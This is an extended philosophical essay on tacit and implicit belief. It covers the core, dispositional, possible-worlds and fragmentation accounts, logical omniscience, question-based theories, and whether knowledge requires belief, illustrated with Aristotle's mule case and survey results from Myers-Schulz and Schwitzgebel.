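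On the core account, Cynthia believes that the number is greater than a million, since this follows at once from what she has stored. To find out whether it is divisible by 3, she can add its digits and see that 3 does not divide the total, 56. This takes her perhaps half a minute. Whether she already believes the answer depends on whether half a minute is quick enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that quickness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what a person tacitly believes and what she could merely work out.

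The lack of a sharp line is a minor objection, since there is none between tall people and others either. A bigger problem is that speed seems to be the wrong thing to measure. Schwitzgebel shows this with the same divisibility rule and the number 112. Anyone who knows the rule can see almost at once that 112 is not divisible by 3, because its digits add up to 4, yet most people seem not to believe this until they have done the sum. If speed were what mattered, someone who calculates quickly would also believe more than a slower person who had stored the same facts, and both would believe less when tired.

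Cynthia would have to try more than 8,000 primes to find the factors of her number by testing one prime after another, so she surely does not believe the answer already. But if someone gave her the two factors, she could confirm in a few minutes of long multiplication that they give her number. A defender of the core account must therefore also say whether an easy consequence is one that a person could easily find or easily check. The zebra and beer examples do not settle this, because she can do both at once.

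The dispositional account gives a better reason for counting only the easiest conclusion as believed. If a form has room for only six digits, Cynthia will see that her card number does not fit, and she would be astonished to hear that it was less than a million. She has no such attitude towards its divisibility by 3, and would probably just accept it if told that the number was divisible. She will have a belief about this once she has added up the digits, but until then she neither expects a particular answer nor relies on one. Some cases remain unclear, such as whether she believes that her number has ten digits if she has never counted them. Schwitzgebel lets whoever is describing her judge how closely her dispositions must match those typical of the belief.

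On Audi's distinction, Cynthia believes only what she has already formed a belief about. At most she is disposed to believe that the number is not divisible by 3. She is hardly even disposed to believe that it has those two factors, since she would not come up with them if asked. She already believes that it is greater than a million if she noticed this when she learned the number, but not if she formed the belief only when somebody asked. Audi's boundary has a clear rationale, because retrieving a belief and forming one are different processes. But Cynthia says yes just as promptly either way, so we cannot tell from her answer which process took place.

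Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think psychologists could test whether people already believe obvious conclusions. They are representationalists, but they think a person literally believes only what she has stored, not what follows from it. They also hold that drawing an inference usually takes longer than activating a stored representation, so someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but not the belief that there are fewer than 127, should be quicker to judge that there are eight. They admit that timing is not decisive on its own, since recalling an old password may take longer than working out that there are more atoms in the universe than presidents named Bush. Schwitzgebel doubts that such tests could separate inference from other sources of delay, such as the time it takes to process the words. A difference in timing would be evidence about what people have stored,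 but it would settle what they believe only for someone who already agreed that believing something means having it stored.

A 1956 experiment suggests that it matters which of two equivalent thoughts a person has in mind. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that Jerome Bruner and colleagues had people sort playing cards. Those asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than those asked to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts. The two instructions describe the same cards, and each description follows obviously from the other. On the representationalist explanation, the second group had to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before they could act. If so, an obvious consequence of a belief does not guide a person in the same way as the belief itself, even when she could derive it in a moment.

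### The man who says the opposite

Aristotle's man has the same two premises as the farmer, but he sincerely says that the animal is pregnant. He would not agree that it is sterile, he would be surprised if no foal came, and he prepares for one. The signs that made it natural to credit Cynthia with so many beliefs all count against crediting him with the belief that the animal is sterile.

The core account nevertheless seems to imply that he believes the animal is sterile, because this follows in one easy step from what he has stored. But his two premises and his belief that the animal is pregnant cannot all be true, and any two of them imply just as easily that the third is false. So, more strangely, he would also tacitly believe the denial of each of these three explicit beliefs, although he would affirm any of them if asked.

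Schwitzgebel suspects that anyone with conflicting representations would tacitly believe everything, since in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the animal is sterile and also not sterile. Since it is sterile, either it is sterile or the moon is made of cheese. But it is not sterile, so the moon is made of cheese. A defender of the core account can reply that few people would find this proof obvious, but that doesn't remove the three denials, because the man could reach each of them by the kind of step the account was designed to allow.

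Someone might repair the account by adding that a person does not tacitly believe anything that conflicts with what he explicitly believes. Then the farmer believes that Bess is sterile, and Aristotle's man does not believe it of his animal. Both verdicts are right, but if the account needs this condition, being easy to derive from stored beliefs is not enough for belief, and we need to know what the farmer has that the man lacks. The most natural answer is the dispositionalist's, that she acts as if Bess were sterile and would say so if asked.

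A dispositionalist can say that the man does not believe the animal is sterile, because he has almost none of the relevant dispositions. He might come to believe it if someone made him consider his two premises together, but that is a disposition to believe in Audi's sense. If believing something includes being disposed to draw conclusions from it, then the man's failure to draw this one also counts slightly against his believing that every mule is sterile. Schwitzgebel says that distraction or faulty reasoning only partly excuses a person and tends to make it vague what he believes. The man shows nearly every other sign of believing both premises, so denying that he believes them would go too far, but we can say that he believes them less fully than someone who had reasoned from them.

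### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel thinks that many questions about what people believe have no yes-or-no answer. In his *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the example closest to the mule case is Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will have to take another route. On each of the next two days, he finds himself driving towards the bridge.

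Schwitzgebel concludes that it is not quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. He compares Ben to a computer that is stable except after a print job. We could call it stable if a child wanted to play games on it and unstable if a friend wanted to print her dissertation, but to describe it carefully we would say when it crashes. Similarly, we should describe what Ben is disposed to do, think and feel in various circumstances, and after that there is no further fact about what he believes.

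Other philosophers give definite answers to cases of this kind. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler tie belief to a person's considered judgment, so on their view Ben believes that the bridge is closed and drives towards it out of habit. David Hunter would judge by Ben's actions and say he believes it is open. Darrell Rowbottom thinks people like Ben switch from one belief to the other, and Brie Gertler thinks they hold both at once. Schwitzgebel acknowledges that none of these philosophers discusses exactly his examples.

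Ben drew the right conclusion when he read the email but failed to remember it on the road, so he drove in a way that conflicted with his judgment. Aristotle's man never drew the right conclusion about the mule, and he both speaks and acts as if it is pregnant. Zimmerman, Gendler and Hunter could therefore all say that he believes it is pregnant, and Schwitzgebel's account gives little reason to call him an in-between case. The in-between verdict would suit a man who tells his neighbour that the mule cannot breed but then prepares a stall for the foal.

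Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that such cases are indeterminate. They think Schwitzgebel describes the cases in too little detail for anyone to tell whether the person has the belief. When a man gradually forgets someone's name, for example, he may have lost the stored representation, or he may still have it but be able to use it only in some circumstances. He might recognise the name when he hears it but be unable to recall it unaided, and psychologists could test for this. They would say that Ben still has his belief about the bridge stored but fails to access it while driving. They admit that their view often conflicts with how we ordinarily describe people's beliefs, but they would rather revise those descriptions. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also dispute Schwitzgebel's claim that in-between cases favour dispositionalism.

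Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also object that dispositions cannot cause anything by themselves. A fragile glass does not break until something hits it. If a dispositionalist says that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what that is. They think it hopeless to identify each belief with a kind of brain state, and if the underlying causes are mental representations, then the explanation is representationalist. They apply the objection to inference, in which believing one thing and believing that it implies another together cause a person to believe the other.

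In the abstract of *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), Schwitzgebel replies that representationalists have a causal problem of their own, because they must say which of a person's many nearly identical representations produced a given action or inference. When Cynthia goes to get a beer, it seems arbitrary to insist that a representation of Lucky Lager in the door moved her, rather than one of beer in the fridge. A dispositionalist can accept that some mechanism in Cynthia's head explains her behaviour without identifying each of her beliefs with a part of that mechanism.

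That reply works well for Cynthia, since we can explain why she got up without choosing between those descriptions, but less well for the man with the mule. He can think of either premise at any time, yet he changes his mind only when he considers them together. Listing his dispositions before and after would record this change without explaining it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favour the idea that people keep their beliefs in separate stores, which are active at different times. If the man keeps what he knows about mules in general in one store and what he knows about this animal in another, he can have both premises without having stored the conclusion.

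## The view that a person can have information for one question and lack it for another

Separate stores of information matter most to philosophers who think that believing something means ruling out possibilities. If each person had only one store, this theory would imply that nobody ever fails to believe what follows from their beliefs.

The theory goes back to *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. It starts from possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. In some possible worlds the man's animal is a mule, and in others it is a horse. He believes that it is a mule if he leaves open only worlds in which it is a mule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives a matching account of knowledge, on which a person knows whatever is true in every world she considers possible given her information.

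The theory makes tacit belief easy to understand. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, give the example of a driver who swerves to avoid a moose. He believes that the moose is larger than a golf ball, though he has never put this into words. Every world he leaves open has a full-sized moose in the road, so he needs no separate belief about golf balls. The theory also connects belief with action. Robert Stalnaker, one of its best-known defenders, holds that a person who believes something is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if that belief and her other beliefs were true.

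### Why the theory leaves no room for a missed conclusion

Let *B* be the set of worlds that a person leaves open, and let *P* be the set of worlds in which *p* is true. The theory defines belief as follows:

The person believes that *p* if and only if *B* ⊆ *P*.

The symbol ⊆ means that every member of *B* is also a member of *P*. Now suppose that *p* entails *q*. Then *q* is true in every world in which *p* is true, and the rest takes three lines:

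1. She believes that *p*, so *B* ⊆ *P*.
2. *p* entails *q*, so *P* ⊆ *Q*.
3. Therefore *B* ⊆ *Q*, which means that she believes that *q*.

The same holds for two premises. If *B* lies inside both *P* and *Q*, it lies inside their overlap, *P* ∩ *Q*, the set of worlds where both premises are true. If the premises together entail *r*, that overlap lies inside *R*, and so does *B*. The man with the mule therefore believes that the animal is sterile as soon as he believes both premises, without the competent deduction that careful closure principles require.

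A theorem of arithmetic is true in every possible world, so *B* lies inside the set of worlds where it is true, whatever *B* contains. Everyone therefore believes every theorem. These results are all forms of logical omniscience, and *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out that they hold however long the sentence is and however little time or memory the person has. An even stranger result is that a person with inconsistent beliefs believes everything. No world where all mules are sterile contains a pregnant mule, so *B* is empty for a man with all three of the relevant beliefs, and the empty set is a subset of every set.

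*Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* (Hoek 2024) repeats Stalnaker's own example from *Inquiry* (1984), which needs only one premise. King William III believed that England could avoid war with France. Avoiding war includes avoiding nuclear war, so the theory implies that he also believed England could avoid nuclear war with France. But William died in 1702 and had no concept of nuclear war. Unlike the driver, who would have agreed about the golf ball if someone had asked him, William could not have understood the question.

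A defender of the view can accept this result. England could avoid wars of all kinds in every world that William had not ruled out, and the belief sounds odd only because we describe those worlds in words he lacked. But this means a person can have beliefs he could not recognise as his own, and most of us do not use "belief" that broadly.

Hoek shows that there is no easy way to block the result while keeping the rest of the theory. Surely anyone who believes that tigers and zebras are striped believes that tigers are striped. The claims "England can avoid war" and "England can avoid war and can avoid nuclear war" are true in exactly the same worlds, so on this theory anyone who believes one believes the other. William believes the first, so he also believes the second, and hence that England can avoid nuclear war. The same argument works for any consequence of any belief. To avoid it, we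 must either distinguish beliefs that are true in the same worlds or deny that people believe the parts of what they believe.

### Dividing the mind

David Lewis proposed another way to limit what follows from a person's beliefs, using a mistake of his own as the example. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), he recalls having thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs are inconsistent, so in classical logic they imply every proposition, yet Lewis did not believe every proposition. He explained that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. Both fragments included the belief that the street and the railway were roughly parallel, but one included only the street's direction and the other only the railway's. When he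 brought the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

Fragmentation replaces the single set *B* with several sets. A person believes that *p* if at least one of her sets lies inside *P*. The derivation above still holds within each fragment, but premises in different fragments no longer combine. Lewis later tentatively suggested the same rule for knowledge, on which a person knows something if and only if one of her compartments knows it.

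Suppose for the moment that the man with the mule has no opinion about whether it is pregnant. His general fragment contains the belief that every mule is sterile, and his field fragment contains the belief that this animal is a mule. The table shows the kinds of world that at least one fragment leaves open.

| Are all mules sterile? | This animal | General fragment | Field fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
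| Yes | A sterile mule | Open | Open |
| Yes | Sterile, but not a mule | Open | Ruled out |
| Yes | Fertile, and not a mule | Open | Ruled out |
| No | A sterile mule | Ruled out | Open |
| No | A fertile mule | Ruled out | Open |

The general fragment leaves open worlds in which the animal is a fertile horse, and the field fragment leaves open worlds in which it is a fertile mule. Neither fragment rules out that the animal is fertile, so the man does not believe that it is sterile. Only the worlds in the top row are open in both fragments, and the animal is sterile in all of them. He can therefore come to believe that it is sterile just by combining the information he already has, as Aristotle thought.

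The man also believes that the animal is pregnant. He thinks of it as a pregnant mule, so this belief belongs in the field fragment, which then leaves open only worlds in which the animal is a fertile mule. That fragment therefore contains the belief that not every mule is sterile, although he would say, if asked, that mules cannot breed. This is better than believing everything, but he still believes both a claim and its denial. The two fragments also no longer have any worlds in common, so he has to give up a belief to combine them, as Lewis gave up his beliefs about the directions of the street and the railway.

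Hoek objects to this feature of fragmentation in general. If we know that someone believes mules are sterile, we ordinarily infer that he does not believe some are fertile. Fragmentation doesn't support this inference, since the second belief may be in another fragment. We could require every pair of fragments to be consistent, but Hoek thinks this would be arbitrary. We would have to explain why the rule covers pairs and not groups of four or five, and how separate fragments stay consistent with each other.

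### Information for a task

Fragments are easier to understand if we ask what each one is for. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) starts with the "reverse" phone books that hackers prized in the early 1980s, which listed entries by number instead of by name. A reverse book contained the same information as an ordinary one, but a hacker could use it to immediately find out who had a given number. With an ordinary book, he might have to read hundreds of pages.

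Memory can work the same way. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H. If someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he cannot recall it. Language models also show this one-way failure. We cannot describe Jack just by saying whether he believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, because that would imply that he can answer either both questions or neither.

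A follower of Audi might say that Jack has no belief until one of the questions prompts him to form it. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack, before he is asked, explains why he can answer one question so easily. The natural answer is that he has a memory that one question brings back and the other does not. But then a full description of Jack must specify which questions bring the memory back, and this is the relativity to questions that Elga and Rayo argue for.

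They describe a person by an *access table*, which pairs each situation in which she might have to use information with the information available to her there. For the man with the mule, the row for "Can mules breed?" contains the fact that they cannot. The row for "What animal is that?" contains the fact that it is a mule. The row for deciding whether to prepare a stall contains the false information that the animal is expecting a foal. (Elga and Rayo count false information as information.)

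The tables can distinguish people who fit the same ordinary descriptions. In one example, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. Another witness picks out beardless men but describes a bearded one to the artist. Both are confused about whether the criminal had a beard, and we might say that both believe he did and believe he did not. Neither description would help the police predict which witness would do what.

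For Elga and Rayo, a person can also have access to information she hasn't stored. They borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't need to care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. An access table can therefore include Cynthia's belief that she has fewer than 101 beers, whether she has stored it or works it out when the question comes up.

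Elga and Rayo reject the view that a person believes whatever is available to her in at least one situation, although it would be the natural extension of the rule for fragments. The mule case provides a good reason to reject it. A friend might ask the man to consider his two premises together. If the conclusion would be available to him then, the view would count it as something he already believes. Elga and Rayo instead apply Schwitzgebel's dispositional test to the behaviour that a person's table predicts, and the man still fails it for the belief that his animal is sterile.

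### A word ending in "mt"

Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to think about it, and many give up. The answer is "dreamt". Yet if a good speller had been told beforehand that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt", she might have thought "I knew that already". If she did know it, she had enough information to answer the question, so it is puzzling that she found it hard.

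The puzzle comes from Lawrence Powers's *Knowledge by Deduction* (1978), where the word was "deny". Elga and Rayo doubt that the speller learns anything new when she solves the puzzle. According to them, she had the information all along and could already use it to write "dreamt" or to check someone else's spelling. Once she solves the puzzle, she can also use it to answer a question that gives her only the last two letters.

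The example shows how someone can have a fact and still fail to answer a question about it, but it is less clear that she fails because her mind is divided. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another explanation of limited access, based on how people process representations. That explanation seems to fit the word puzzle at least as well. A reader could keep her whole vocabulary in one store and still need time to search it, just as the hacker needed time to search an ordinary phone book.

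The man with the mule also differs from the speller in that he would be surprised, and might argue, if someone told him that his animal was sterile. He could not honestly reply that he already knew. Elga and Rayo's explanation of "dreamt" therefore supports the claim that he has each premise available for some questions and not for others, but it does not show that he has the conclusion.

### What the logicians offer instead

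Logicians and computer scientists have tried to avoid logical omniscience without dividing the mind. Hector Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) distinguishes what a person actively believes from everything that follows from it. Explicit belief depends on *situations*, which, unlike possible worlds, can be incomplete or inconsistent, so a sentence may be true, false, neither or both in a situation. A person explicitly believes what is true in every situation she leaves open, and implicitly believes what is true in every possible world compatible with those situations.

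For the man's animal, the rule about mules amounts to "either it is not a mule or it is sterile". In a situation where the animal both is and is not a mule, the rule is true because the animal is not a mule, and the premise that it is a mule is also true. But nothing in the situation makes it true that the animal is sterile. If the man leaves such a situation open, he explicitly believes both premises but believes the conclusion only implicitly.

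That verdict is right, but the explanation is odd, because it depends on the man's allowing for an animal that both is and is not a mule, which was never his trouble. In Levesque's logic, anyone who explicitly believes two things also explicitly believes their conjunction. The man would therefore have already joined his premises and still lack the conclusion, whereas Aristotle says he failed to join them. Once we add his belief that the animal is pregnant, no possible world fits his explicit beliefs, so he implicitly believes everything.

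Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), keep possible worlds and add a set of sentences of which the person is aware. She explicitly believes something if she implicitly believes it and is aware of it. The theory correctly implies that William III had no explicit beliefs about nuclear weapons, since he was not aware of anything to do with them. Its result for the man with the mule depends on what "aware" means. If it means having the necessary concepts, or having the question in mind, he is aware of the conclusion, because he is thinking about whether the animal will have a foal. The theory then wrongly implies that he believes it is sterile. If being aware of a sentence means having worked out whether it is true, the theory gives the right answer, but only by requiring, as the strict view does, that he draw the inference first.

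Hoek adds that the awareness approach does not allow a rational person to have inconsistent beliefs, so it cannot describe the man once he believes the mule is pregnant. Fagin and Halpern's paper on awareness also contains a logic for people with inconsistent beliefs, in which a person reasons in separate frames of mind. This logic is a form of fragmentation, and it leads to the same conclusion about the mule case as Lewis's theory.

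*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella 2007) compares awareness with three other approaches: listing the sentences a person knows, counting her as knowing whatever her algorithm can compute, and allowing impossible worlds. In some settings all four can represent every possible state of knowledge, but in others, especially those involving probability, not all of them can. But if a logic can represent any pattern of knowledge, its ability to represent the man's pattern does not explain why he has it.

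### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, makes a similar complaint about fragments. He first asks what they are supposed to be. Psychologists have found separate memory systems, including different ones for animals and for tools, but identifying fragments with these systems would not explain how a person can fail to connect two beliefs within one system. Norby imagines someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that anything with eight legs is an arachnid, and that octopuses are not arachnids. A picture of an octopus might remind her of her beliefs about octopuses but not her beliefs about spiders, although both are about animals.

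Whether a person can recall a piece of information can also depend on a small cue. She might be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone gives her the letters "Sal". If a fragment is whatever information comes to mind in response to a particular cue, then there are nearly as many fragments as cues, and the boundaries between them shift constantly.

Norby then argues that the theory is empty. A defender might propose the law that if you believe something, and the fragment containing that belief is active, you will behave as if it were true. But Norby thinks that "active" here means only that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding your behaviour. So the law reduces to the claim that when you are disposed to behave as if something is true, you are disposed to behave as if it is true. Psychologists could improve on this by discovering when particular beliefs become active. But Norby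 says those discoveries would then explain the behaviour, and we could stop talking about fragments.

A weaker law would be that a person who believes something will behave in *some* circumstances as if it were true. Norby replies that this is also true of things we merely accept for the sake of conversation. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may also call him "the man with the gold tooth", and so behave in that conversation as if the tooth were gold, even though I know it isn't.

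Elga and Rayo reply that behaving as if something were true in one situation is not enough for belief, and my remarks about the tooth are a small part of what a real belief would lead me to do. They do not try to match fragments to parts of the mind. They compare access tables with ordinary decision theory, which describes how confident people are without specifying how the brain produces that confidence. The situations in a table should be narrow enough to account for as much of a person's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. A table explains a person's actions by showing that many of them fit one pattern.

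This reply succeeds only if each fragment can explain more than one mistake. Suppose the man prepares a stall, tells his neighbour about the coming foal and turns down an offer for the animal because he expects to own two. If the same missing fact about mules explains all three actions, one reminder should correct them all. A theorist who put that fact in a separate fragment would predict this, and the prediction could be wrong. But if the man needed a separate reminder for each action, the theorist would have to add a new fragment every time, and Norby's charge would be fair. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version, in which the fragments are real memory stores, is easier to refute, because psychologists could find that there are no such stores. Norby's evidence about cues also threatens this version the most.

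### Hard mathematics

Some failures to draw an inference do not seem to involve any division of information. Hoek points out that a person looking at a scrambled Rubik's cube can see everything she needs to solve it. An ideally rational person would know the solution at once, but most of us do not, and it is hard to see which two pieces of information we have kept apart.

Dividing a mind into more fragments does not help the theory account for mathematical ignorance. Cynthia could not find the two prime factors of her library card number. But those primes multiply to give that number in every possible world, so this is true in every world that any of her fragments leaves open. The theory therefore implies that she believes it. It also implies that she cannot believe anything false in mathematics, unless one of her fragments leaves open no worlds and so contains every belief at once.

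Schwarz cautions in *Logical omniscience* that the evidence here is how people behave. They say that they do not know the twelfth digit of pi, complain about their change after miscounting it, and make stupid moves at chess. We do not observe that they lack confidence in necessary truths, because "credence", the technical term for degree of confidence, belongs to a theory. A theory may explain the behaviour in any way that works.

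Stalnaker explains mathematical ignorance as ignorance about language. The numeral on Cynthia's card could have stood for a different number, and a true equation in our notation could have expressed something false. She may leave open worlds in which the equation does express something false, although the two primes have the same product in every world. Her information about the notation can then be spread across her fragments, and she brings it together by calculating.

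This fits someone who is learning what the symbols mean, but it fits Cynthia less well. She knows the few simple rules for writing, adding and multiplying numbers, and those rules settle every product. If she ever had all of them in one fragment, that fragment would also contain everything that follows from them, including the factors of her card number. Stalnaker must therefore say that she keeps the rules in separate fragments even while she uses them in a long multiplication. That is possible, but the only reason to think so is that the theory requires it.

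In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) model reasoning more realistically. They assign a person different degrees of confidence for different choices she might face, and let batches of "obvious" logical information become available to her as her attention shifts. She can then consider whether it is worth thinking further, and in which direction. On their view, rationality requires her to be competent at logic, but not omniscient. Kipper and his co-authors object that the information available for any one choice is still closed under entailment, so the original problem recurs for each choice.

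Hoek replaces fragments with questions. On his theory, a belief is an answer to a question, and a question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. William had no belief about nuclear war because he had never drawn the distinctions that the question requires. If one question is part of another, as "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", a rational person's answers to them must agree. If neither question is part of the other, she may leave her answers unconnected. In an example very close to Aristotle's, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but he has not connected these facts. He looks in his diary, finds nothing for Wednesday evening, and concludes that he is free.

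For the man with the mule, "Are all mules sterile?" and "Is this a mule?" are separate questions, and neither is part of the other. He draws the inference when he asks a larger question that includes both, along with "Is this animal sterile?". The theory also avoids the two-fragment account's awkward result that he must believe some mules are fertile, because he can answer whether the animal is a mule and whether it is pregnant without answering whether all mules are sterile.

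But Cynthia remains a problem, as Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal show in *Idle Questions* with the example of Chip, whose debit card has the security code 107. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" settles whether the code is prime, so Hoek counts "Is the code prime?" as part of the larger question. On this view, if Chip believes the code is 107 in answer to the larger question, he also believes that it is prime, and even that it is the 28th prime number. Likewise, Cynthia cannot have a belief about what her card number is without having a belief about its factors.

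Their chess example suggests why. A competent player can take in a whole position at a glance, though recording which of the possible positions it is would take about 133 bits. Recording whether there is a forced checkmate takes only one bit, but she may be unable to work that out in any reasonable time. The question whose answer takes more bits to record is therefore the easier one for her. She lacks time to calculate, which neither fragments nor questions measure.

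Kipper and colleagues therefore propose that to believe something is to be disposed to use a procedure that leads one to act on it in normal circumstances, usually fairly quickly. Cynthia has a quick procedure for filling in her card number on forms but none for finding its factors. Their account has no general rule that people believe the consequences of their beliefs, even the easy ones. But one procedure often produces many beliefs. Most people test whether a number is divisible by 6 partly by testing whether it is divisible by 2, so someone who believes that 294 is divisible by 6 will usually believe that it is even. Someone who had only memorised a list of multiples of 6 might not believe that 294 is even.

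The proposal leaves a good deal to judgment, since we have to decide which circumstances are normal for a given belief and how quick is quick enough. But it plausibly describes the farmer and Aristotle's man. When the farmer wonders whether one of her animals might foal, she first considers what kind of animal it is, so she believes that Bess cannot foal, that Bess will not have twins and that a stud fee for Bess would be wasted. The man could have used the same procedure, but he looked at the animal's belly instead.

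## The view that knowledge does not require belief

Aristotle's man looks at the animal's swollen belly, says that it is pregnant and gets a stall ready. He does not believe that it is sterile, so on the strict view he does not know that it is, because nobody can know something without believing it. If knowledge does not require belief, anyone who denies that he knows the animal is sterile will need another reason.

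Most philosophers have found it too obvious to need much argument that knowledge requires belief. They find it hard to see how a man could know that he has hands without believing it. Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, add that knowledge involves a fit between mind and world, which is missing when a person fails to believe a truth. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, point out that we can challenge a speaker's right to make an assertion by saying "You don't know that", "That isn't true" or "You don't believe that". Their explanation is that we should assert only what we know, and that knowledge requires both truth and belief. But "You don't believe that" may work simply because it accuses the speaker of insincerity, which is a fault in an assertion whether or not knowledge requires belief.

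Some critics hold that knowledge excludes belief. Gruber (2023) defends this view in *Either you know or you've gotta believe* and finds it in Thomas Aquinas and in the Oxford philosopher John Cook Wilson, who wrote that "the man who knows does not believe at all what he knows". The fact that people say "I don't believe it, I know it" does not establish the view. People also say "I don't have some of the money, I have all of it", and as Rose and Schaffer point out, nobody concludes that a person with all the money lacks some of it. Even if knowledge did exclude belief, that would only remove an obstacle to saying that the man with the mule knows, and would give us no reason to think that he does.

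More moderate critics accept that knowledge and belief usually go together and look for exceptions. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, begin with one from a play by Eugene O'Neill. A captain's ship sank three years ago, and he was the first to hear of it, but he still watches for it. His son tells the doctor that the captain knows, "but he won't believe", and audiences have no trouble understanding the line.

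### The man who thought he was guessing

The best-known exception comes from Colin Radford's *Knowledge – By Examples* (1966). Jean, a French Canadian, tells his friend Tom that he knows no English history. Tom quizzes him anyway. Jean hesitates, needs prompting and is fairly sure his answers are wrong, yet he gets five out of ten right, including that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. When Tom tells him he was right, Jean says he may have "picked that up on a Shakespeare course or somewhere".

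Radford thinks that Jean knew the date all along. Jean answered 1603 because he had once learned the date and retained it, which is what it means to remember something, so his answer was not luck. Radford later summarized the argument as "He remembers, so he knows." Since Jean thought he was guessing, and guessing badly, he seems not to have believed his answer.

Several philosophers, including Keith Lehrer and Roy Sorensen, replied that Jean does not know the date, because he does not believe it. That reply can persuade only people who already accept that knowledge requires belief. Ambardekar, in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, offers a better reply, which is a dilemma. If Jean has good grounds for doubting his answer, they count against it, and he no longer has enough evidence for knowledge. If he has no such grounds, he is being irrational, perhaps because something deeper is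 wrong with his thinking, and it is implausible to credit him with knowledge.

The first half of the dilemma fits Jean well. He cannot recall studying the subject, and half of his answers are wrong, so if Tom had wanted to find out when Elizabeth died, he would have been unwise to rely on Jean. The second half is weaker. A person can lose confidence for a minute without much being wrong with her mind, and later versions of the story rely on this possibility.

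A few philosophers replied instead that Jean does believe that Elizabeth died in 1603. L. Jonathan Cohen thought that we deny him the belief because we look only at his behavior during the quiz, and that we might credit him with it if we looked at a longer stretch of his life. David Armstrong suggested that Jean believes both that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she did not, and that we notice the second belief and wrongly conclude that he lacks the first. Armstrong also said that the case was too unclear to test a theory of knowledge, and most philosophers did not pursue it further.

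Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel think he gave up too early, because an unclear case can still be evidence. Suppose two theories agree about every clear case, but only one implies that there should be cases in which a person clearly knows something but it is unclear whether they believe it. Finding such cases would favour that theory.

### What people say about five cases

Radford and his critics agreed that the dispute depended partly on how English speakers use "know" and "believe", but nobody had surveyed English speakers about it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wrote five short stories and gave passers-by on the University of Wisconsin at Madison campus a questionnaire about them.

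The first story improves on Radford's. Kate has studied hard for a history exam, and a few hours earlier she recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend. She reaches the last question, which asks for that date, just as the teacher announces that one minute is left. She panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603", thinking she is guessing.

The second is about Ben, the driver who read an email about the closed bridge. In this version he plans to turn off at Russell Street, but the next morning he puts on a favourite album and drives straight past it.

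Juliet, a professor, insists that student athletes are as capable as anyone else. Her department head's study and her own records support her. But she talks down to athletes and is surprised when one of them writes the best essay. Jamie has just watched part of a horror film in which aliens hatch in taps. She agrees that the film is unrealistic, but when her friend goes to pour a glass of water, she shouts "No! Don't do it!" before she has time to think. Tim's wife is having an affair. She has called him by her lover's name and once confessed, though she took it back when he insisted she was joking. Tim angrily denies anything is wrong, yet he frets when she is late and keeps picturing her at dinner with a stranger.

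Each person read one story and answered one question, either whether the character knew the fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

| Character and claim | Said the character knows | Said the character believes |
|---|---|---|
| Kate: Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Jamie: only water will come out of the tap | 83% | 30% |
| Juliet: her athletes are as capable as her other students | 63% | 23% |
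| Ben: the bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Tim: his wife is cheating on him | 87% | 67% |

Across the five stories, 77 per cent of answers attributed knowledge and 41 per cent attributed belief. The gap was statistically significant for Kate, Jamie and Juliet, but not for Ben or Tim. For Ben, 20 out of 30 people attributed knowledge and 15 out of 30 attributed belief, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

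In another version of the case, Kate writes "1613", which is wrong, so she cannot know it. Only 27 per cent said that she believed it, so the low figure for belief does not depend on her also having knowledge. This counts against the suggestion that people avoid "believes" when the stronger word "knows" would also be true, as we avoid saying that someone has some of the money when she has all of it. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel, who ran this test, also asked 40 people directly whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, and 21 said yes.

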